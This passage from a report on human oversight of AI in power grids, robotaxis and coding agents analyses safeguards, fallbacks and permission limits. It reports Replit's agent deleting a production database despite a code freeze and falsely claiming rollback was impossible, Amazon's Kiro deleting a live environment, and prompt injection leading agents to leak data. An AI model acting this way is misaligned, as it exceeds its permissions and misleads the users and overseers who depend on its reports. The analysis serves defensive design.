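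Where AI changes how equipment is controlled, the agencies recommend intervention points, which are conditions that call for a person to intervene. The trigger can be a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. For example, software might adjust a pump freely while a tank is between 40 and 80 per cent full, but have to wait for an operator outside that range or if a second level gauge disagreed with the first. This takes less of operators' attention than approving every adjustment, but it works only if the designers chose the right triggers and the plant can safely wait for their decision.

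The recommended fallback is conventional automation or manual operation. A utility should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant switches to the fallback, and its emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Conventional controls can also break limits, as the cooling trials showed, so they need testing under the conditions in which they would take over. Manual operation may be unreliable if the operators on duty have not practiced it for years.

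A third recommendation is that the plant send data out to the AI system, preferably through a one-way connection, without giving the AI standing access to the plant. An attacker who took control of the AI could then read the exported data, but neither the attacker nor a malfunctioning AI would have a ready path to the pumps. This limit is stronger than most forms of human approval because it is external to the AI and does not depend on anyone staying alert.

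It also largely determines how much authority the AI has. A system that only receives exported data can only advise, because it has no way to send commands back. A utility that wants AI to run equipment has to open a path for commands or put the AI inside the plant, and other protections then matter much more.

### Why protective layers must be independent

The agencies list among the dangers that someone could manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures. The small calculation below shows how much this could matter, using illustrative numbers that do not describe a real plant.

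Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a tank and makes a dangerous error once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Two protective layers stand between that error and an accident. One is a relief device, which opens when the pressure is too high, and the other is an automatic trip, which shuts off the pump. Each fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it. An accident requires all three failures, so if they are independent the expected rate is

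0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year,

or one in 100,000 years. Now suppose that the AI can also alter the trip, and that whatever makes it mishandle the pressure also makes it disable the trip. The trip then fails every time it matters:

0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 accidents a year.

That is one in 1,000 years, a hundred times worse, although each part on its own is as reliable as before. The next table adds two intermediate cases.

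| Situation | Dangerous errors a year | Relief device fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Independent layers, but the AI errs ten times as often | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A faulty AI disables the trip one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.11 | about 0.00011 |
| A faulty AI always disables the trip | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |

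In this example, a mediocre controller with independent layers is ten times safer than a good controller that can defeat the trip. It is much easier to deny the AI access to the trip than to get back to the original figure by improving the AI alone, which would mean reducing its dangerous errors to one in 1,000 years. Nobody could confirm that rate from experience.

A trip in a separate box may still not be independent of the AI system. A faulty pressure sensor shared by the two can give both wrong readings, as a faulty thermometer could in the cooling examples, and a shared computer or password can let one fault or one intruder affect both. An AI system might also have a good reason to adjust the trip, such as preventing unnecessary shutdowns, just as Boeing had a good reason for disabling the 737's column switch. The calculation also assumes that the relief device and the trip fail independently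 of each other, which may be wrong if the same contractor neglects both.

The agencies suggest in their guidance that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values towards anomaly detection as an operator gains experience. This looks risky, because replacing the fixed values could leave one learned model checking another, possibly with the same data. Anomaly detection makes sense as an addition to fixed values, since it may detect subtle faults that they would miss.

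*Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, an industry article from EEPower, recommends that utilities be able to show actual network separation between AI and control systems, since a policy statement alone proves little. It also recommends logging every retraining of a model the way a utility logs a changed setting on a protection relay, the device that disconnects faulty electrical equipment.

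### What AI controls today

Grid operators mostly describe AI as a source of advice. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Control-room staff get forecasts and recommendations so that they can act sooner, but they still make the decisions.

Security rules have limited the use of some newer AI tools in grid operations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power network. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national energy laboratory NLR, reports that NERC's security rules did not allow cloud services for this work as of December 2025. This was a substantial external limit because most leading LLMs run in the cloud, although the rules were written for security rather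 than to restrict AI. The laboratory responded with a model that could run on the operator's own premises, or even on a laptop. That would satisfy the rule but would not address the problem of false output.

In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, OATI, a grid software vendor, describes three deployments that are moving from pilot to production. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously. The utility's finance chief said that accountability and risk management would remain with people. The utility declined to say which processes it would automate, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents will handle invoices or tasks closer to the equipment.

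Direct control is easier to find among the grid's customers. Some AI systems adjust heating and cooling in large buildings, and others delay electricity use until a cheaper time of day. Emerald AI sells software that coordinates reductions in data centres' power use when the grid is short of power. Its head of product told Utility Dive that the software doesn't directly control the operations of the utility or the data centre, and that utilities keep full authority over when to call for a reduction. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, and how often and for how long reductions may happen. The data centre also sets a minimum level for its own power use. This is the company's own description, but the arrangement is sensible because each party limits how the software can affect its operations.

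There is much less public information about water systems than about electricity systems. The agencies mention dams and wastewater treatment as places where operational technology can hurt people, but their map of AI uses is not specific to water. Neither electricity nor water utilities publish full lists of what they let AI do.

### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reported that the first filings are due within 60 days, by mid-November, and that officials consider the effort one of the first of its kind in the country.

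Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The regulators' concerns largely match CISA's and include hallucination, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and what the commission calls "functional brittleness", presumably a tendency to fail when conditions change. Utility Dive also quotes the regulators as acknowledging that the extent of AI use in New York's utilities "remains unclear".

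The AI uses that regulators already knew of are relatively low-risk because none of them involves opening circuit breakers. Utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity demand. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room on the network for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to decide where to cut back vegetation. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping. A mistake in any of these uses could still be expensive, and an overlooked tree can bring down a power line.

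The audit does not impose any limits yet, and the commission intends to use the answers to decide what rules it needs. This order is reasonable, since a rule written without an inventory could miss the systems that matter. According to EEPower's article, most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, much of it inside vendors' products with no single person responsible for it. If that is right, the utilities may struggle to complete the inventory themselves.

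The usefulness of a list of the utilities' AI systems will also depend on what the utilities record about each one. The commission defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which covers both a drone-image classifier and a pump controller. A list of only names and purposes would make the two look alike. Regulators would learn much more from a record of what each system can change, what happens when it is switched off, and whether it can reach any protective layer.

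Connecticut may conduct a similar review. In October 2026 its attorney general and its consumer counsel, who represents ratepayers, petitioned the state's utility regulator for one. Keller (2026) reported in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they want to know whether AI helps manage electric, gas and water systems, and that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. They also requested the level of human oversight for each system and information about outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

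### RAND's simulated grid

An inventory of individual systems would not show how they behave together. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper adapts an earlier model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

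The simulation has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much demand to take on for their customers. The researchers measured the grid's performance by its total welfare, which in simplified form is

aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

The number λ is large, so a serious imbalance outweighs everything else. At each step, the simulation randomly cuts some operators off from communications, then picks one operator and lets it change its plan if it is still connected.

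Operators usually choose the option with the highest payoff. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*T* × payoff), where a higher *T* means a stronger preference for the best one. With *T* equal to 1 and two options worth 10 and 5, an operator picks the worse option about once in 150 choices, or about seven times in a run of 1,000 steps.

In a simulation, Tapia and colleagues gave some operators an "AI" advantage. They tested four separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer lost connections, and a stronger preference for the best option. They ran the simulation 50 times at each level of adoption, with 1,000 steps per run.

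Only giving operators a wider choice of production or demand levels reduced the grid's performance. Operators with AI could jump to any permitted level, while those without it could only move to one near their current level. With one or three AI operators of each kind, welfare rose and stayed high. With six of each kind, some runs dropped to a much worse state, and more runs did so with ten and twelve.

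The cause was the size of the mistakes. An operator that can change its output by any amount will occasionally make a large, bad change. The next operator to act may be unable to correct it, because it is the wrong kind of operator or has reached its own limits, or it may make another mistake. Operators that change their output in small steps make small mistakes, which the others can compensate for.

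RAND's summary for general readers gives a different explanation, in which operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of operators with it. But the simulation does not represent confusion or understanding. In this model, "AI" only means freedom to make large changes, so a human operator with the same freedom would have had the same effect. The original model gave every operator that freedom, and when the RAND team reproduced it, many runs ended in the same bad state and none of those recovered.

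The most useful result is therefore that the collapses stopped when the researchers confined the AI operators to small steps too. Welfare settled at about −970,000, compared with about −15,000 in the best mixed cases and −4.5 million in the bad state. Limiting the size of each change reduced welfare, but by much less than the failure it prevented. The filter in the room-cooling example involved a similar tradeoff.

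Tapia and colleagues also recommend human oversight. They may well be right, but their simulation doesn't test this, since no simulated person reviews or vetoes a decision. They also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model's results, and they warn that other algorithms may behave differently. The simulation leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which are how large blackouts often spread. The results are a reason to study the combined effect of many AI systems, but a regulator can't use them to set a limit on the number of systems.

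### The case for more autonomy

People who want AI to do more in the control room usually point to speed, efficiency and a shortage of experienced staff.

A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance continuously, and wind and solar power make forecasting and correction harder. An American Public Power Association summary of a NERC white paper on AI describes growing recognition that real-time operation is becoming more complex. RAND describes AI as part of a grid that works by the second, faster than human operators can respond. The simulation gives some support to the argument for using AI for speed, since giving AI operators more frequent turns did no harm. But automation that acts quickly does not have to use machine learning. Protection relays already disconnect faulty equipment faster than a person could, using fairly simple logic. CISA and its partners also note that some AI systems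 may be too slow for the strict timing that operational technology requires.

AI can make electricity systems much more efficient. RAND researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. AI that shifted electricity use to other times barely affected prices, though it improved reserves and smoothed demand. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

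Most of the benefit in that study came from adjusting many buildings a little, which does not require giving AI authority over power stations or transmission lines. Using AI to improve forecasts does not require giving it any authority. Santee Cooper's finance chief told Utility Dive that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that emergency power for a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour. A more accurate forecast would save much of that money even if a person made every purchase.

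Staffing is a harder problem. Jeremy Renshaw, AI director at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, says in E&E News' *Wanted* that grid operators are "already stretched to the limit". EPRI and the French grid operator RTE have supported a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which developers build AI to operate a grid. Vikas Singhvi, also of EPRI, says in OATI's article that operators have more data and more scenarios to consider, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. If they are right, asking operators to approve every AI action would add to their workload, as the cooling recommendations did for Google's operators.

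A shortage of skilled people also makes it harder for humans to take over from an AI system. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group partly out of concern that with less human oversight, people can end up understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the network. Operators who rarely run the grid themselves will be less able to take over, and they will most likely have to do so during a storm or an equipment failure unlike anything in the AI's training data. Knuckey, a columnist for the trade publication RTO Insider, argues that the industry must define "reliable AI" before it brings unpredictable behaviour into systems designed to be predictable.

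More autonomy seems easiest to justify where each action is small, the physical system can tolerate a mistake, and the AI cannot alter the protective layers. Adjusting the heating in an office building meets those conditions, but switching transmission lines during a storm probably does not, even though operators most need help then. A utility that wants AI control because it is short of staff also needs a fallback that a small staff can run, which in practice means keeping its conventional automation working and testing it regularly.

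## Driverless taxis that stop and ask for help

When a driverless taxi needs help, the person who answers may be on another continent, whereas a grid operator who takes over from an AI system is already in the control room. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026, the company reported that it had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide (Waymo, 2026).

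The assistants answer questions from a car's software, but the car still drives itself. This is a form of human approval in which the software controls when a person is consulted, and the fallback is for the car to wait where it is. Both safeguards make sense when a single car needs help, but on 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars in San Francisco needed them on the same evening.

### The San Francisco blackout

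That day a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E helped cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they usually cross without help. But sometimes the software sends an assistant a request to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

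Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections until somebody answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had not stopped sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations rather than immediately cancel trips in progress, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

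Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. That is nearly two stops per car, though some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), treat 1,593 as the number of cars. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle the kind of crossing for which it was requesting permission.

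*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stationary Waymos blocked seven public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, although the city had already messaged the company to avoid the area.

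Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension stopped new rides but did not move cars already blocking streets.

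SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and believes that its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. But Waymo had been warned about the hotline. During another emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

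### How a queue gets out of hand

Remote help can work well for months and then fail within minutes if requests surge. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 800 cars on the road, and each makes three requests an hour that take one minute to answer. That is 800 × 3 ÷ 60 = 40 requests a minute, which 60 staff can handle. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car makes 30 requests an hour. Now 800 × 30 ÷ 60 = 400 requests arrive each minute. The staff can still answer only 60, so the backlog grows by 340 a minute.

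The queue can't grow that fast for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After about five minutes, more than 600 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing once the moving cars send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each moving car asks for help every two minutes, so this happens when 120 cars are moving and sending 60 requests a minute. The other 680 are stationary, each for about 11 minutes at a time.

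The table compares two remedies. It ignores random bunching, which would make every row somewhat worse.

| Situation | Requests per hour from each moving car | Staff | Cars standing still once the queue settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 3 | 60 | about 38 |
| Blackout | 30 | 60 | 680 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 30 | 120 | 560 |
| Blackout, software asks less often | 4 | 60 | 50 |

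Doubling the staff gets only 120 more cars moving, while software that seldom needs help solves the problem without extra staff. Waymo's real surge was clearly milder than this one, since its cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours, but the weakness is the same. A small team can serve a large fleet in ordinary traffic because cars need help largely independently of one another. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, much as a shared faulty sensor can defeat two protective layers together.

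### What Waymo changed

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests. It told the regulator that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask less often about dark traffic signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert so managers can act sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers.

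After human approval failed, Waymo responded by relying on it less, as Google did with its cooling controller. This seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, since the cars had successfully crossed thousands of them. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Waymo is ready for a different emergency. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has for the cars in operation.

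Better software in each car may not be a complete solution either. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

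Waymos stopped again in November 2026, this time in water after heavy rain flooded some streets in San Francisco. One blocked a crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the company suspended its service in the city. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in Texas. Making the cars less likely to drive into deep water can make them more likely to stop in the middle of an intersection, and vice versa.

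### The Cruise crash

A fallback can also do harm by moving the car. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

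Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible fallback, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash or obstruct an ambulance, as the blackout showed. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is underneath the car or caught against it. If someone is, the car has to stay still until somebody has looked, however much traffic it holds up. A rule to clear the lane after a collision therefore needs an exception, which the software can apply only if it has detected where the person is.

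Human approval would have suited this situation much better than it suited the blackout, because such a crash is rare and involves one car, which can wait a minute for an answer once it has stopped. The assistant would still have needed a way to find out that someone was under the car, since a camera view of a clear road ahead could have led to the wrong advice.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV's only formal penalty at the time was to suspend or revoke the permit. After the October crash, it took Cruise's permit away, amid claims that the company had misrepresented the event by pausing a video before it showed the dragging.

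Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in the car. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business and kept the technology for driver assistance in private cars. The alleged concealment matters as much as the software fault, because a regulator that doesn't know how a fallback failed can't judge whether the company has fixed it.

### The crash record

The case for leaving driverless cars alone is that they seldom hurt people. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026 it covered 271 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a difference of 55, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes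 with any injury, a difference of 841.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) explains that Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and the miles people drive in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo must report every contact, so the company applies a 32 per cent correction to the human injury figures. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

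Independent researchers have found much the same. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, published a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read 736 federal crash reports involving automated vehicles and kept only the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

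Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than the human rate. Its overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results also depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report.

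Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects some of the critics' objections. One is that the comparison sets Waymo's new cars, with their expensive sensors, against a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to claims about the driving software. It matters less to a city deciding whether to admit the cars, because its streets already have old cars and distracted drivers.

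Koopman objects that such totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. The blackout is evidence for his view, because crash rates don't count an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars were safer on a limited scale, but he warns that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report their driverless mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies' crash rates are hard to calculate.

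Deaths are also too rare to compare. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 of them die in crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have caused between three and four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so one or two deaths more or less would greatly change the comparison. The human benchmark also covers surface streets, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page, so the comparison is of little use for freeways.

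Even with these limits, the safety record is the strongest argument against restricting autonomy by default. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. In early 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. If human drivers covered that distance during a one-week shutdown, these figures imply about 12 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because robotaxis often drive empty between trips and nobody would replace those miles. A regulator should still count those injuries among the harms of grounding the fleet.

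### California's new rules

California has since given its regulators ways to limit driverless cars without taking them off the road. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law, AB 1777. It can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, bar its cars from certain types of road or from driving in certain weather, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

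Several rules address what went wrong in the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials near a car must be able to reach remote staff by voice just as quickly. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of such an order and can lose all or part of its permit for violations.

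The DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who advise the car, from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time. Both need training and a valid driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car. A foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines, an arrangement that a San Francisco supervisor had questioned at the March hearing. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote operations.

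Remote staff can also give bad advice. Every robotaxi company told Senator Edward Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

The new reporting rules don't cover stops that end with the car driving on by itself. Companies must tell the DMV about each "immobilization", which means a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. On 20 December, more than 96 per cent of Waymo's 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so the definition would have covered at most about 64. The 30-second rule covers only calls from emergency officials, not the time a car spends in the road waiting for an assistant. A limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits would address the problem more directly.

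San Francisco wants more than the DMV has required. The city can't regulate driverless cars itself because the state does, so SFMTA asked the state to make companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans with local agencies, and share data on where and how long their cars stop. Waymo had told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in that proceeding.

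Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notices began on 1 July 2026, and companies have 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The notices carry no set fine. Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what happens as a result of the notices.

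The rules also require evidence before a company can give its cars more autonomy. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before the DMV will permit driverless tests. This requirement can exclude a bad system, but the distance is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 miles, while human drivers in the IIHS study crashed about once in 246,000 miles. Most of the evidence that a system is as safe as a person therefore has to come after driverless tests begin.

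### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the DMV imposed a narrow restriction on Waymo, barring its driverless cars from all California freeways and calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Between the recall and the ban, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

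Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is a weak defence when the people at risk are road workers on foot and the same fault has returned after a recall. A freeway-only restriction also fits the evidence well, because it leaves the cars on surface streets, where their crash record is good, and removes them from the roads where that record provides the least evidence and mistakes happen at higher speed.

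Waymo withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued another recall later that month, to correct how the software handles closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, Waymo can test on California's freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel.

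## AI agents with access to live computer systems

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because a freeway is a clearly marked place with few entrances. An AI agent working on a company's computers has no comparable physical boundary. It can reach whatever its passwords and permissions allow, and it can delete a customer database about as easily as it can read one. Two accidents in 2025, one at the software company Replit and one at Amazon, happened because those permissions were broader than the job needed, and neither company blamed an attacker.

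### Replit's code freeze

Replit offers an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). On 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted his entire database anyway.

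Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which holds real, live data, and said this should never be possible. The agent was supposed to work where programmers write and test software, but it also had access to the live data, and Lemkin's instructions were apparently the only safeguard.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces Lemkin's post saying that the rollback worked, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of the feature that explicitly includes database changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped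 database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also explained its behaviour, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of why it did something without a reliable record of why. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

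Replit offered a refund, began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and developed a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works even if the agent ignores all of the user's instructions.

### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other organisations, has a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. An environment is the machines, settings and software that a service runs on. Engineers often repair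 a broken test system by deleting and rebuilding its environment, but this is a bad way to repair a live system because customers can lose service during the rebuild.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places the region in China. No customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* noted that Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

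According to an AWS spokesperson in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. The engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected, so the spokesperson called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Despite their tone, the two accounts can both be true. The newspaper's sources, four Amazon employees, describe which action the software chose, and Amazon describes what made the action possible. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But if the employees are right, the excess permission led to an outage only because an agent used it. An experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live service's environment, and the permission might have remained for years without causing harm.

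Amazon's explanation is also a good reason to limit what agents can access. If the access controls were the cause, then Kiro's usual request for permission before acting was not enough to protect the service. The engineers let Kiro make certain changes, but that doesn't mean anyone knowingly approved the deletion. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory before anyone gets access to production systems.

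### Instructions and permissions

An LLM agent works in a loop. The model receives a text containing the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the results of earlier steps. It generates a command, other software runs the command, and the result is added to the text. An instruction in that text such as "Don't change anything during the freeze" makes a forbidden command less likely, but the goal, an error message or a misleading document in the same text may make that command more likely.

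Withholding a database permission from an agent prevents it from taking an action even if it disregards an instruction not to. When the agent sends a command, the database checks what the agent's account may do and rejects anything else, whatever the model's reason for generating the command.

Security specialists have come to share this view. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse and three colleagues at AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control". One of their concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The risk is greatest when one agent has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can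 send messages outside the company, because a hidden instruction can then make it send the data to the attacker. Removing any one of these abilities eliminates most of the risk.

An agent can also cause damage by following instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both, destroying evidence, because its permissions allow it to.

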